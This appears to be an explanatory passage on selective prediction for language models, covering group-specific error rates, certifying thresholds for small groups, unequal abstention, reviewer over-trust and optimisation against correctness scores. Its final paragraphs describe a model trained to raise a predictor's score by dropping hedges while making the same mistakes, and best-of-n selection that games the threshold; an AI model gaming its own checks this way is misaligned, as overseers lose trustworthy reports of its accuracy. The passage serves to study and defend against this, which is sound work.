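A system can meet an overall error limit and still have a high error rate for one group. Suppose 5% of accepted answers to easy questions are wrong, and 20% of accepted answers to hard questions are wrong. If 80% of accepted answers are to easy questions, the overall error rate is 8%. If that share falls to 40%, the overall rate rises to 14%. People who mostly ask hard questions get an error rate close to 20% in both cases.

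In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested selective prediction on multiple-choice questions grouped by topic and difficulty. When the mix of groups changed, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds for each group, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on one dataset, but their coverage (the share of questions they answered) fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder dataset, Qwen3-4B abstained on every question, and Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on its worst group was still slightly above the limit.

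Separate thresholds are also hard to certify for small groups. Thirty error-free answers support a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the error rate. If the operator tests five groups and divides δ, the 5% chance that a bound is wrong, equally among them, the bound rises to 14%. The operator may therefore have to either use an uncertified threshold for a small group or withhold answers from it.

A system that abstains more often for one group can harm that group even if few of the answers it gives them are wrong. The best threshold for one of Mishra and colleagues' medical probes varied widely with writing style, so a single threshold could withhold right answers mostly from people who write in a particular way. Operators can check for this by comparing groups on both the share of right answers withheld and the error rate among accepted answers.

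Reviewers and users may also trust unflagged answers too much. The weaker model in the first table makes 200 errors per 1,000 answers. If users with no predictor check carefully and catch 70% of the errors, 60 get through. With the predictor, reviewers correct the 120 flagged errors. But if users then assume unflagged answers are safe and catch only 10% of the other 80 errors, 72 get through, more than before. With the stronger model, reviewers see about 16 right answers for every wrong one, and may start approving flagged answers without checking them. Adding some unflagged answers to the review queue would provide labels for audits and give reviewers a reason to examine each answer on its merits.

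A score can also become less reliable when a system optimizes for it. Suppose a predictor accepts 10% of wrong answers. If the base model samples 30 wrong answers to a hard question and the system returns the one with the highest score, that answer has a 96% chance of passing the threshold, assuming independent samples. An operator who selects answers this way should set the threshold using selected answers.

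Training the base model to raise the predictor's score makes the same problem worse. If the predictor learned from a judge that marks hedged answers as wrong, the model can get a higher score by dropping its hedges while making the same mistakes. Training can also change the model's hidden states, so a probe may stop working even if the answers look similar. A developer who trains on the score therefore needs new labels for the trained model's answers, and preferably a second predictor that was not used in the training.
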